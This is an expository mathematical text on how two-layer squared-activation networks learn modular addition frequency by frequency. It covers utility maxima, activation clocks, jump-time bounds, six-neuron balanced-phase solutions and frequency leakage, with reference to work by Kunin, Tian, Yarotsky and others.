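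The paper by Marchetti and colleagues has the same two lead authors as the earlier work but does not repeat the claim about local maxima. Its theorem for general groups identifies only the highest utility. For two inputs, the proof reduces the problem to maximizing Σ M_k α_k³ subject to Σ α_k² = 1. Substituting α_k = √q_k gives the sum above.

In a linear network, by contrast, the utility is quadratic, and almost every starting direction leads to the strongest mode. With whitened inputs, a pair of input and output directions that puts a share q_j of its squared length into mode j has a utility of at most ½ Σ s_j q_j, where s_j is the mode's singular value. Suppose the singular values are 4 and 1, and the pair lies entirely in the weaker mode. Moving a share ε² to the stronger mode adds 2ε² to the utility and subtracts 0.5ε². The utility rises however small ε is, so the weaker mode is a saddle.

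Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, proves a similar result for networks with squared activations and one-hot inputs. He studies an energy function of a neuron's input weights alone. Up to a constant, it is the square of the highest first-plateau utility the neuron can reach with a unit-length output vector. For modular addition with odd p, each frequency gives a local maximum of the energy, all of the same height, and there are no others. For even p, the maximum at frequency p/2 is twice as high, but the other frequencies still give local maxima. With a linear activation, Tian finds only a global maximum.

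### How the starting weights select a frequency

If there are several local maxima, a neuron's starting weights decide which one it approaches. The sum formula for the utility makes this process fairly easy to follow, because no term contains more than one frequency. As long as the neuron is small, each frequency in it evolves as if the others were absent:

d|u_k|/dt = g_k |v_k| |w_k| cos φ_k,

with corresponding equations for |v_k| and |w_k|. The squares of the three lengths all change at the same rate, 2g_k |u_k| |v_k| |w_k| cos φ_k, so their differences stay constant. As the waves grow, these differences become small compared with the lengths themselves, and the three lengths become nearly equal in proportion.

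The phases also adjust as the waves grow. A direct calculation shows that the quantity

|u_k| |v_k| |w_k| sin φ_k

stays constant under these equations. If all three lengths grow tenfold, their product grows a thousandfold and sin φ_k shrinks to a thousandth of its earlier value. Since the waves can grow only while cos φ_k is positive, φ_k approaches zero, which is the phase condition in the theorem.

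Once the three waves have the same length r and the right phases, they follow

dr/dt = g_k r².

This is the equation for a small factor in the three-factor linear network, with g_k in place of s. If r₀ is the starting value of r, then r would become infinite at time 1/(g_k r₀). In the real network, the neuron becomes active shortly before then, and the approximation stops holding. But the frequency with the earliest such time becomes large while the others are still small, so it dominates the neuron. Among waves that start with equal lengths and the right phases, this is the frequency with the largest product |x̂[k]|³ r₀.

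The table shows the outcome for three neurons in the running example, assuming each starts with the right phases and with waves of equal length in u, v and w.

| Starting lengths at frequencies 1, 3 and 5 | Times at which they would become infinite | Frequency the neuron approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 6.3, 51, 405 | 1 |
| 0.001, 0.01, 0.01 | 63, 51, 405 | 3 |
| 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | 632, 506, 405 | 5 |

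In the second neuron, the waves of frequency 1 start a tenth as long as those of frequency 3. At equal length they grow eight times as fast, but they are still only about 0.005 long when frequency 3 takes over. In the third neuron, even the weakest frequency comes to dominate because it has a large enough head start.

In a linear network, modes grow exponentially while they are small, so a stronger mode eventually overtakes a weaker one that had such a head start. Smaller starting weights leave more time for this. In the modular-addition network, dividing all starting weights by ten makes every time in the table ten times longer without changing their order, so each neuron approaches the same frequency as before.

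Most neurons in a random network do not start with the right phases, but this often matters little. If the three waves start equally long and φ_k is 90 degrees, they would take only about 21 percent longer to become infinite than with the right phases. Phases near 180 degrees cause much longer delays because the waves first shrink. For a neuron to turn toward a frequency with half the coefficient of another, that frequency's waves must start about eight times as long, if both frequencies have the right phases. This rarely happens with random weights, so most neurons in the running example should turn toward frequency 1 on the first plateau. If two coefficients differ by only 10 percent, the weaker frequency's waves need to start only about a third longer, and many neurons will turn toward it.

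The strongest frequency still has the highest utility, but not every neuron turns toward it. A neuron's growth depends on its starting weights as well as its utility, so utility alone does not determine which neuron becomes active first. Kunin and colleagues found groups of neurons at the end of their simulation, but the neurons may have been divided differently on the first plateau. Some neurons that ended at frequency 3 may have turned toward it from the beginning, while others may have first turned toward frequency 1.

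A neuron of the second kind can still change its frequency while it is dormant. Once other neurons have learned frequency 1, that frequency's term disappears from the utility, and the frequency-1 waves in dormant neurons stop growing. The waves of other frequencies continue from their current lengths. If the neuron had almost finished turning toward frequency 1, those lengths are very small and the new turn takes a long time.

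### Other losses and activations

Similar equations apply to networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) study one-hot inputs and smooth activations in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. Near zero, these activations are approximately a linear term plus a quadratic term. When the network trains on the whole table from small weights, the linear term largely averages out, and the quadratic term gives each frequency in a neuron its own approximate equation. The first frequency whose solution becomes infinite dominates the neuron, and its phases satisfy the alignment condition in the limit.

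Wang and colleagues also trained networks with GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, on a table in which a tenth of the training labels were random. With weight decay, most neurons shrank toward zero. The few that grew had most of their Fourier power at a single frequency. This agrees with the theory under conditions quite different from those of Kunin and colleagues, although weight decay also influenced which neurons survived.

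With one-hot inputs, all coefficients are equal, so only the starting weights can favor one frequency within a neuron. In part of their analysis in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this competition between frequencies by starting each neuron with a single frequency.

Alignment can fail with ReLU, an activation that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the expansion into a linear and a quadratic term does not apply. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) considers one ReLU neuron trained with cross-entropy on the full table, without weight decay. The neuron may die and output zero for every pair, or stay active and memorize a single entry of the table. Training does not force it toward a single frequency in either case.

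## Which frequency is learned first, and when

A dormant neuron's starting weights and the coefficients of x determine how long the neuron stays dormant and which frequency it turns toward. The first neuron whose weights grow large enough to affect the output therefore determines which frequency the network learns first.

### From utility to a jump time

A dormant neuron with length ℓ and direction n grows at the rate dℓ/dt = 3ℓ²U(n). Dividing by −ℓ² gives an equation for 1/ℓ whose right side no longer contains the length:

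d(1/ℓ)/dt = −3U(n).

If the neuron starts at length ℓ₀, integrating gives

1/ℓ(t) = 1/ℓ₀ − S(t), where S(t) = ∫ 3U(n) dt from the start of training to time t.

Kunin and colleagues call S the accumulated utility. In AGF, a neuron counts as active when its length reaches 1, so the jump time is when S first reaches 1/ℓ₀ − 1.

In a two-layer linear network, the utility is quadratic and the length follows dℓ/dt = 2ℓU(n). The solution is ℓ(t) = ℓ₀e^(S(t)), where S is now the integral of 2U(n) over time, so the length reaches 1 when S = ln(1/ℓ₀).

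| Starting length | Accumulated utility needed, quadratic case | Accumulated utility needed, cubic case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 |

The utility U(n) depends only on the neuron's direction, not on the size of its weights. If the starting weights have typical size α, the waiting time therefore grows like ln(1/α) in the quadratic case and like 1/α in the cubic case.

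The threshold of 1 is a convention, but the choice hardly matters in the cubic case. For a neuron that starts at length 0.01, lowering the threshold to 0.5 would reduce the required total from 99 to 98 in the cubic case and from 4.6 to 3.9 in the quadratic case.

### A lower bound for modular addition

To compute a jump time exactly, one has to know the neuron's utility at every moment while it turns. Kunin and colleagues instead derive a lower bound by replacing the utility with its maximum, √(2/(27p³)) · |x̂[ξ]|³, where ξ is the strongest frequency not yet learned. S then grows at most at three times this rate. For small ℓ₀, where the −1 in the threshold is negligible, the jump time is at least about

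√(3/2) · p^(3/2) / (η ℓ₀ |x̂[ξ]|³).

The equations above set the learning rate η to 1. Any other η multiplies the gradient and so divides all the times by η. Here ℓ₀ is the largest starting length among the neurons, because the longest neuron has the lowest bound.

Halving a coefficient makes the bound eight times larger. The effect of p depends on the encoding. For a one-hot vector, all coefficients stay at 1 as p grows, so doubling p makes the bound about 2.8 times larger at a given ℓ₀. For a cosine of fixed amplitude, the coefficient is proportional to p, so doubling p makes the bound about 2.8 times smaller.

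In the running example, p is 20 and the bounds are as follows.

| Frequency | Coefficient | Bound in units of 1/(ηℓ₀) | Earliest jump time for ℓ₀ = 0.01 and η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 694 |

The times have the ratio 1 : 8 : 64, although the coefficients differ only by factors of two and four.

A neuron can jump exactly at the bound only if it has the best possible direction from the start. In the cubic case, turning toward that direction takes up a fixed share of the plateau, so the jump can come considerably later. Each frequency accounts for 6 of the 60 independent directions in a neuron's weights (a sine and a cosine in each of u, v and w), so a random neuron typically has about a tenth of its squared length at frequency 1. Even if those waves have equal lengths and the right phases, they need about √10, or 3.2, times as long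 as the bound. For larger p this factor is about √(p/2), because each frequency has a smaller share of the weights.

The bound is therefore more useful for comparing frequencies than for predicting when a particular run will jump. To predict the jumps, Kunin and colleagues ran AGF numerically, including the turning, from the same starting weights as gradient descent. The result closely followed the growth of the three frequencies in their simulation. This checks AGF on one network but doesn't test the bound's assumption of instantaneous alignment.

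### The same race in linear networks

In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights of size α, the waiting time before a mode of strength s is learned is about ln(1/α)/s. Modes with strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 therefore have waiting times in the ratio of roughly 1 : 2 : 4. At any nonzero α the differences are slightly smaller, because Saxe's exact waiting time also contains the logarithm of s. For example, if modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 all start at 0.000001 (α = 0.001), the waiting times are 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91, a ratio of 1 : 1.9 : 3.6.

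The wider spacing in modular addition, with waits in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64, comes from the cubed coefficient of x in the utility. The third weight factor only changes how the wait depends on α. In a linear network with three factors, the wait is also proportional to 1/α, but strengths of 4 : 2 : 1 still give waits of 1 : 2 : 4, apart from small corrections.

### Times from the start of training

The bounds in the table all count from the start of training. They are not separate waits that follow one another. To see why, consider only the part of a neuron at frequency k, and let R be the length of that part, so that R² = |u_k|² + |v_k|² + |w_k|². The equations for the three waves give

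dR/dt ≤ 3M_k R²,

where M_k is the highest utility available at frequency k. Equality holds when the waves have equal lengths and the right phases. Learning another frequency leaves this inequality unchanged, so the part at frequency 3 keeps growing throughout the first plateau and after the first drop.

Suppose a neuron of length 0.01 consists entirely of frequency 3 from the start, with the right phases. By time 11, the earliest the first jump can happen, it has grown only to about 0.0114. It needs about 76 more units of time and becomes active at time 87, as in the table. If its wait began only after the first jump, frequency 3 would not jump until time 98.

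The distinction matters more when the coefficients are close. For coefficients of 10 and 9, the bounds are 0.11 and 0.15 in the same units, so the second jump could come only 0.04 units after the first. Adding the two bounds as if they were successive waits would put the second jump at 0.26. Two jumps 0.04 units apart may look like a single step on a graph of the loss.

Kunin and colleagues also give a version of the bound that starts from any earlier jump and uses the length of the longest dormant neuron at that moment. This version can be very weak. For example, if a dormant neuron is turning toward frequency 1 and has reached length 0.5 when other neurons learn that frequency, the bound allows the next jump less than two units of time later. But the actual wait depends on the neuron's frequency-3 part, which is tiny because nearly all of its length is at frequency 1.

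### A clock for each neuron and frequency

The frequencies in a dormant neuron evolve separately, so each neuron-frequency pair has its own time at which it would become large if nothing intervened. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) call this time an activation clock and derive a formula for it in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*.

The derivation uses the two conserved quantities of the wave equations. Let q be the common change in the squares of the three wave lengths, B the constant value of |u_k| |v_k| |w_k| sin φ_k, and ρ_u, ρ_v and ρ_w the starting squares. This leaves a single equation:

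dq/dt = 2g_k √((ρ_u + q)(ρ_v + q)(ρ_w + q) − B²).

If the phase angle φ_k starts within 90 degrees of zero, q grows from the outset, and the clock is

T = (1/2g_k) ∫ dq / √((ρ_u + q)(ρ_v + q)(ρ_w + q) − B²), with q running from 0 to infinity.

Otherwise q first falls until the square root is zero and then rises, which takes longer. The integral is finite because the integrand falls off as q^(−3/2). With only two weight factors, the integrand would fall off as 1/q and the integral would diverge. The waves would then grow exponentially without becoming infinite in finite time, so the waits in this quadratic case are logarithmic instead.

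A poor starting phase delays learning. If the three waves have equal lengths, the formula gives the following learning times for different starting phases.

| Starting phase angle φ_k | Clock relative to a start with the right phases |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 90° | 1.21 |
| 150° | 2.0 |
| 170° | 3.4 |

If the two input waves have length r and the output wave starts at zero, the learning time for frequency k is π/(2g_k r). This is only 57 percent longer than if the output wave also started with length r and the right phase.

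### When a weaker frequency wins

Kunin and colleagues conclude that the network learns frequencies in order of decreasing Fourier coefficient. But a neuron can align with a weaker frequency, so the order depends on which neurons activate first.

A weaker frequency is most likely to be learned first in a network with few neurons. The table gives two possible neurons in the running example, each with equal wave lengths and the right phases.

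| Neuron | Wave length at frequency 1 | Wave length at frequency 3 | Clock for frequency 1 | Clock for frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.010 | 32 | 51 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.012 | 63 | 42 |

If B is the only neuron, it becomes active at frequency 3 at time 42. With A added, the network learns frequency 1 first, at time 32, and B still becomes active at frequency 3 about ten units later. Each additional neuron gives the network another chance to learn the stronger frequency early.

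The weaker frequency gets as many chances as the stronger one, but in a wide network its best start is unlikely to be eight times better. With Gaussian weights, wave lengths far above the typical one are extremely rare. Yarotsky and colleagues' analysis of the earliest clocks implies that the time needed by the fastest of H neurons shrinks only like 1/√(ln H) as H grows. In a very wide network, the best starts at different frequencies are therefore nearly equal, and the coefficients determine the order in which the frequencies are learned.

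Unequal starting lengths can also reverse the order. If one neuron starts much longer than the others and mostly contains frequency 3, it may become active before any neuron becomes active at frequency 1. With the right phases, this requires it to start more than eight times as long as the others, however small the weights are.

In a two-layer linear network, the smaller the starting weights, the larger the head start a weaker mode needs to be learned first. To be learned before a mode of twice its strength, it needs a starting length greater than about the square root of the stronger mode's. If the stronger mode starts at 0.0001, the weaker one has to start above about 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. If the stronger mode starts at 0.000001, the factor is about a thousand. Random starting weights of comparable size therefore cannot change the order in the limit of small weights, unless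 the strengths are equal.

Slow alignment is a third possibility, but it is rarely enough on its own when the coefficients are well separated. With equal wave lengths, slowing the learning of frequency 1 by a factor of eight would require its phases to be within about one degree of the worst possible angle, 180 degrees, in every neuron that might otherwise win. For coefficients that differ by 10 percent, the corresponding factor is only 1.33, and a phase angle beyond about 107 degrees is enough.

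### A proof for a related network

Yarotsky and colleagues prove that such clocks determine the whole course of training in a related model. Its neurons multiply their two inputs' contributions instead of squaring their sum, and the target is a sum of orthogonal components, each of which a single neuron can learn. In the limit of vanishing starting weights, gradient flow goes through the clocks in the order they run out. When the clock for a neuron and a component runs out, the neuron learns that component unless it has already learned another one or another neuron has already learned that component. Either way, the remaining clocks continue without a reset.

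The theorem holds for almost every Gaussian initialization and at all times except the jumps themselves. In one simulation, six neurons learned four components with strengths 1.7, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, and the loss dropped more sharply around the predicted times when the initial weights were smaller. If there are fewer neurons than components, the network learns only as many components as it has neurons, and a weaker frequency can keep a stronger one from ever being learned, at least in this model.

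Modular addition fits the theorem if the weights are complex numbers. With real weights, each frequency and its conjugate form a two-dimensional block that one neuron cannot learn alone, and Yarotsky and colleagues only conjecture how training proceeds. The theorem doesn't cover the network of Kunin and colleagues, which has real weights and squares its inputs. The clock formula still applies to that network's first plateau, because the amplitude and phase of each real wave form one complex number that follows the same equation.

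### Why the limit needs a new unit of time

Theorems about stepwise learning usually let α go to zero. Every jump time then goes to infinity, so the steps can be seen only after rescaling time.

Kunin and colleagues show that if θ(t) gives a dormant neuron's weights under the cubic equations, then cθ(ct) also solves those equations for any positive number c. Smaller starting weights therefore only slow the neuron down, and the timing stays the same when time is measured as αt. Yarotsky and colleagues use this rescaled time, while Kunin and colleagues get the same effect by setting the learning rate to 1/α. In the quadratic case, time is measured in units of ln(1/α), as in Pesme and Flammarion's theorem.

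Yarotsky and colleagues credit Jacot and colleagues with finding that a deep linear network leaves the first saddle in a time of order ln(1/α) if it has two layers, and of order α^(−(L−2)) if it has L > 2 layers.

The final growth of a neuron takes about the same time whatever its starting length. In the running example, an aligned neuron at frequency 1 needs about one unit of time to grow from length 0.1 to 1. That is about 9 percent of the total wait if it starts at 0.01 and 0.9 percent if it starts at 0.001. In rescaled time, the rise becomes vertical as α goes to zero.

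*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) describes a similar separation in the quadratic case, where each path through the network has its own transition time proportional to ln(1/α), and the change that follows does not take longer as α shrinks. But the steps sharpen much more slowly in this case. An aligned neuron growing from length 0.01 to 1 spends half of that time going from 0.1 to 1, and one that starts at 0.001 still spends a third.

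## At the drop: neurons of one frequency grow and cancel each other's errors

Once a neuron becomes active, AGF begins what Kunin and colleagues call cost minimization, in which the active neurons settle at a minimum of the loss. One neuron cannot lower the loss much, because squaring its inputs produces one wave that the target contains and eight that it does not. Several neurons with different phases can cancel those eight waves.

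### What a single neuron adds to the output

Suppose that x has phase zero, as in the running example, and let ω = 2πξ/p. The neuron's vectors u, v and w are cosines of frequency ξ with the same amplitude U and with phases s_u, s_v and s_w. The inner product ⟨u, a·x⟩ then equals U|x̂[ξ]| cos(ωa + s_u). With the abbreviations

a′ = ωa + s_u, b′ = ωb + s_v, c′ = ωc + s_w,

the neuron's output at position c is

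U³|x̂[ξ]|² (cos a′ + cos b′)² cos c′.

Expanding the square gives

(cos a′ + cos b′)² = 1 + ½ cos 2a′ + ½ cos 2b′ + cos(a′ + b′) + cos(a′ − b′).

Multiplying by cos c′ turns each cosine on the right into two waves, for example

cos(a′ + b′) cos c′ = ½ cos(c′ − a′ − b′) + ½ cos(c′ + a′ + b′).

An aligned neuron satisfies s_u + s_v = s_w, so c′ − a′ − b′ is ω(c − a − b). The target at this frequency is (2|x̂[ξ]|/p) cos(ω(c − a − b)), which is the same wave. The other eight waves are errors. The largest, cos c′, comes from the constant 1 in the expansion. It is twice as large as the wanted wave and is the same for all inputs.

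Together the eight unwanted waves have eight times the average squared length of the wanted one. If the neuron grew until its wanted wave matched the target, the errors would add far more to the loss than the match would remove. The loss is lowest when the wanted wave reaches a ninth of the target, which removes only a ninth of the frequency's contribution to the loss. In the running example, one neuron at frequency 1 lowers the loss from 6.56 to 6.01, although that frequency contributes 5 to the loss. Unequal amplitudes in u and v make the result worse.

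### The lower bound and its phase conditions

Kunin and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 gives the lowest loss that any number of neurons at frequency ξ can reach. For a centered x, it is

L ≥ ½‖x‖² − |x̂[ξ]|²/p,

and six or more neurons can attain it.

To see where the bound comes from, let m be the coefficient of the wanted wave in the network's output, as a fraction of its coefficient in the target. The wanted wave is orthogonal to the unwanted ones, so the loss splits into

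L = ½‖x‖² − |x̂[ξ]|²/p + (|x̂[ξ]|²/p)(1 − m)² + E,

where E is half the average squared length of the unwanted waves. The last two terms cannot be negative. They are both zero when m = 1 and the unwanted waves cancel.

Each neuron contributes to an unwanted wave with a certain size and phase, which can be drawn as an arrow with that length and angle. The wave disappears from the output if the neurons' arrows add up to zero. For neurons with amplitudes U, V and W, this has to hold for each of the following arrows:

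- length W(U² + V²) at angle s_w
- length WU² at angle s_w + 2s_u, and again at s_w − 2s_u
- length WV² at angle s_w + 2s_v, and again at s_w − 2s_v
- length WUV at angle s_w + s_u − s_v, and again at s_w − s_u + s_v
- length WUV at angle s_w + s_u + s_v

A nonzero phase of x turns all the arrows for a given wave by the same angle, so it does not affect whether they cancel. We say that neurons whose arrows cancel in this way have balanced phases.

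According to the theorem, the loss reaches the bound only under these conditions, but there is an exception when 4ξ is a multiple of p, as with frequency 5 and p = 20. The waves containing +2a′ and −2a′ then coincide, so only their sum has to vanish. The bound and the solution below still hold.

### A solution with six neurons

Give six neurons the same amplitudes, and let θ be 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees in turn. Each neuron gets the phases

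s_u = 2θ, s_v = −θ, s_w = θ.

These satisfy s_u + s_v = s_w, so every neuron is aligned. The table lists the nine waves and the phase at which each neuron contributes to them.

| Wave | Size relative to the wanted wave | Neuron's phase |
|---|---|---|
| cos(c′ − a′ − b′), wanted | 1 | 0 |
| cos c′ | 2 | θ |
| cos(c′ + 2a′) | ½ | 5θ |
| cos(c′ − 2a′) | ½ | −3θ |
| cos(c′ + 2b′) | ½ | −θ |
| cos(c′ − 2b′) | ½ | 3θ |
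| cos(c′ + a′ − b′) | 1 | 4θ |
| cos(c′ − a′ + b′) | 1 | −2θ |
| cos(c′ + a′ + b′) | 1 | 2θ |

The six contributions to the wanted wave all have phase zero, so they add up. The contributions to cos c′ point in six evenly spaced directions and cancel. For 2θ and 4θ, the contributions point in three evenly spaced directions, two in each, and for 3θ they point in two opposite directions, three in each, so every unwanted wave cancels.

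For N neurons, let θ run through the multiples of 360/N degrees. The arrows cancel unless one of the numbers 1 to 5 is a multiple of N, so this choice works exactly when N is 6 or more. For six neurons, this is the solution Kunin and colleagues give, apart from sign changes in u and v that the squaring removes. They write out the even case and state that odd N is similar.

The amplitudes follow from requiring m = 1, which gives

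UVW = 4/(N p |x̂[ξ]|).

For six neurons at frequency 1 in the running example, each amplitude is about 0.15. The function that the group computes is

f(a, b)[c] = (2|x̂[ξ]|/p) cos(ω(c − a − b) + s_x),

where s_x is the phase of x̂[ξ]. This is exactly the frequency-ξ part of (a + b)·x, for every pair of inputs.

Tian (2024) finds a similar number for one-hot inputs in *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets*. He writes the loss in terms of sums over neurons, most of which must be zero, and builds exact solutions from small sets of weights that each satisfy some of these conditions. One family of solutions uses six neurons per frequency, and another combines groups of four and six. About 95 percent of the solutions that gradient descent found with weight decay matched these constructions exactly.

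A wide network does not need such a precise arrangement. If N aligned neurons have equal amplitudes and random phases, their wanted contributions grow in proportion to N, while the unwanted ones partly cancel and grow only as √N. These neurons can then remove about N/(N + 8) of the frequency's loss (93 percent for 100 neurons) before their phases adjust. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that phases are uniformly distributed across the neurons of trained two-layer networks.

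### One neuron at a time or a whole group

Theorem 5.2 describes a group of neurons with the same frequency, but AGF activates only one neuron in each round. For the modular-addition proof, Kunin and colleagues assume that a whole group activates at once, which they call a technical simplification.

The difference affects the predicted loss curve. The table shows how much of a frequency's loss a group of aligned neurons can remove if they have equal amplitudes and evenly spaced output phases. Less regular groups of two to five neurons may remove somewhat more.

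| Neurons at frequency 1 | Share of its loss removed | Loss in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 6.01 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4.90 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 2.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.56 |

If the neurons activate far enough apart in time, the loss should pause at intermediate levels like these. Suppose two neurons start aligned with frequency 1, with lengths 0.01 and 0.008. On the original utility, they activate at about times 11 and 14, while the first takes only about 0.3 units of time to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final contribution. Smaller starting weights lengthen the gap between the two activations but do not change how long the rise takes. With a fixed number of neurons and random starting weights, the members of a group therefore do not activate together in the limit of vanishing α. They activate closer together in a wide network, where many neurons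 have similar starting lengths.

When one neuron activates, it also changes the utility of the dormant ones. The residual now contains 8/9 of the wanted wave, plus the active neuron's errors with their signs reversed. If a dormant neuron is aligned with the same frequency and has the same phases as the active neuron, its utility falls to zero, because the active neuron already gives that combination of waves its best size. If instead its output wave is half a turn away from the active neuron's and both input waves are a quarter turn away, its utility rises to 4/3 of its earlier value, because it would cancel some of the errors. Averaged over all aligned phases at this frequency, the utility is 8/9 of its earlier value.

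Dormant neurons therefore tend to turn away from phases already in use, and those with helpful phases grow faster. More neurons can keep joining the frequency until the residual no longer contains it, so training itself helps spread the phases, in addition to the random start. But this does not prove that gradient flow always assembles a complete group. In slides for a conference talk, Kunin (2025) calls AGF an ansatz (an assumed form of the solution) for gradient flow and asks whether a general conjecture can be proved.

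### What remains after the drop

Once the group has reached the lower bound, the residual is

r(a, b) = (a + b)·x⁻,

where x⁻ is x without frequency ξ and its conjugate. The remaining task is again modular addition, with one wave fewer in the target. The inputs still contain frequency ξ, but a dormant neuron no longer gains anything from responding to it, so the dormant neurons go on turning toward the frequencies left in x⁻.

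The next group does not disturb the first. Two neurons interact in the loss only through the product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, which is zero when their output vectors have different frequencies. The loss of the active neurons thus splits into one part for each frequency. The neurons that learned ξ are already at the minimum of their part and stay there while the new group reaches its own. Repeating the argument gives the loss after k frequencies:

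L = Σ |x̂[ξᵢ]|²/p, with the sum running over the frequencies not yet learned.

In the running example, this sum falls from 6.5625 to 1.5625, then to 0.3125 and finally to zero.

Kunin and colleagues assume at least 3p neurons for the full sequence. When p is odd, there are (p − 1)/2 frequencies, so six neurons for each makes 3(p − 1). Their simulation with p = 20 has only 18 neurons, but its encoding vector contains just three frequencies, which still leaves six neurons for each.

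The network's outputs for selected inputs, plotted at four points during training, matched the encoding vector more closely each time. By the end, the output vectors had separated into groups by dominant frequency, and the phases within each group were spread out, as the theorem requires.

The numerical AGF run that closely matched this simulation activated the neurons one by one. The agreement supports AGF's alternation between dormant and active neurons but does not test the assumption that a whole group activates together.

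### The same equation as a three-factor linear mode

For a balanced group, the whole drop reduces to an equation for the single number m. Kunin and colleagues compute where the drop ends but not how it unfolds, so the derivation here goes beyond their paper.

Suppose N neurons consist entirely of frequency ξ, are aligned, and have balanced phases. In every neuron, the waves in u, v and w have the same length r. Any other active neurons form balanced groups of the same kind at other frequencies, and the dormant neurons are exactly zero. The network's output at frequency ξ is then m times the target, without errors, and the residual at that frequency is 1 − m times the target. Each neuron therefore grows as it did on the plateau, only more slowly by this factor:

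dr/dt = g r² (1 − m), with g = √(2/p³) · |x̂[ξ]|³.

All neurons follow the same equation, so their lengths stay equal. Their phases stay fixed because the residual contains no errors that could shift them. If the conditions hold at the start, they hold throughout training.

The learned fraction is proportional to r³:

m = N|x̂[ξ]| r³/√(2p).

Differentiating gives dm/dt = 3(m/r) · dr/dt, and replacing r by its value in terms of m yields

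dm/dt = K m^(4/3) (1 − m), where K = 3g (√(2p)/(N|x̂[ξ]|))^(1/3).

This is the equation for one mode of a three-factor linear network, du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u), with u = sm. The matching strength is

s = √2 · |x̂[ξ]|²/(p N^(1/4)).

With six neurons per frequency, the three frequencies of the running example behave like linear modes with strengths of about 4.5, 1.1 and 0.28. These strengths depend on the square of the coefficient, while the waiting times depend on its cube. The extra factor arises because neurons that start with equal length produce a larger u at a stronger frequency.

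The table gives the exact solution for neurons that start at length 0.01.

| Frequency | Time at which m = ½ | Time from 10 to 90 percent | Final length of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 87 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 696 | 10.8 | 1.30 |

Halving the coefficient makes the rise about 6.3 times slower, so the drops for weaker frequencies are less steep as well as later and smaller. The neurons at frequency 1 never reach length 1, at which AGF counts a neuron as active. AGF keeps the residual fixed until a neuron reaches that length, so these neurons grow too far in AGF and then shrink during cost minimization.

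The balanced start plays the same role as Saxe and colleagues' start without crosstalk in linear networks: a special arrangement of the weights removes the interactions, and gradient flow preserves that arrangement. Random weights do not satisfy the conditions exactly, and the remaining errors can matter a lot. As long as a single neuron stays at one frequency, it follows the same equation with 1 − 9m in place of 1 − m, so it stops growing at m = 1/9 instead of m = 1. A group with partly balanced phases should fall between the single neuron and the balanced group, and its phases keep turning as it grows.

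### Whether neurons stay on their frequency

The argument so far assumes that neurons at frequency ξ acquire no other frequencies while they are active. In Theorem F.4 of their appendix, Kunin and colleagues state that if all active neurons are at ξ, the gradient of the loss has no component along any other frequency. They write that every term in the gradient is a cosine that depends on a or b and therefore averages to zero, but they do not print the full expansion. The expansion shows that the theorem has an exception at frequency 3ξ.

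Let h be a wave of another frequency k, and consider what happens if a little of h is added to the vector u of one neuron. The slope of the loss in this direction is

−2 avg[⟨h, a·x⟩ (A + B) ⟨w, r⟩],

where A and B are the neuron's two inner products, as before. The factor ⟨h, a·x⟩ is a cosine of frequency k in a, and its size is proportional to |x̂[k]|. The sum A + B contains cos(ωa), apart from its phase. The residual r is the target minus the network's output. The target part does average to zero for every k other than ξ and its conjugate.

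But squaring has put cos(2ωa) into the output. The product of the three factors therefore contains, with all phases set to zero,

cos(ωa) · cos(2ωa) · cos(2πka/p).

The first two cosines multiply to ½ cos(ωa) + ½ cos(3ωa). If k = 3ξ, the whole product averages ¼. The gradient then changes the neuron's weights at frequency 3ξ, if x contains this frequency. The same happens to the vector v through cos(2ωb). The output vector w has no such term, so the leak starts only in the input weights.

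For the running example, the three frequencies give different results:

- Frequency 1 leaks into frequency 3, where x has a coefficient of 5.
- Frequency 3 would leak into frequency 9, but x does not contain it.
- For frequency 5, 3ξ is 15, which is the conjugate of 5 itself, so no new frequency appears.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for a single active neuron at frequency 1. Suppose its input weights may also contain frequency 3, so that cos a′ in its output becomes cos a′ + e cos 3a′, and cos b′ changes in the same way. The wanted wave keeps its size, and the average square of (cos a′ + cos b′)² changes from 2.25 to approximately

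2.25 + e + 6e².

This is smallest at e = −1/12, so a small amount of frequency 3 with the right sign reduces the errors. Because x̂[3] is half of x̂[1], the relative amplitude of frequency 3 is twice as large in the weights, about a sixth of the amplitude of frequency 1. This leak is visible in the weights but barely affects the loss. The neuron now removes 11.3 percent of the frequency's loss, up from 11.1 percent.

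Balanced phases stop the leak entirely. The terms with cos(2ωa) enter the output through the arrows at angles s_w + 2s_u and s_w − 2s_u, which Theorem 5.2 requires to cancel. The same holds for v and the arrows with 2s_v. Once these arrows cancel, the output contains no wave that could combine with cos(ωa) to make frequency 3ξ. The equation for m therefore remains exact, and a group at the lower bound of the loss has no tendency to leave its frequency. The theorem fails only when neurons are large enough to affect the output but their phases are not yet balanced. This happens to the first neuron of a group if it activates well before the others.

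Wang and colleagues derive the separation of frequencies under cross-entropy only to leading order, and they do not claim that it holds throughout training. For general groups, Marchetti and colleagues assume that alignment continues.

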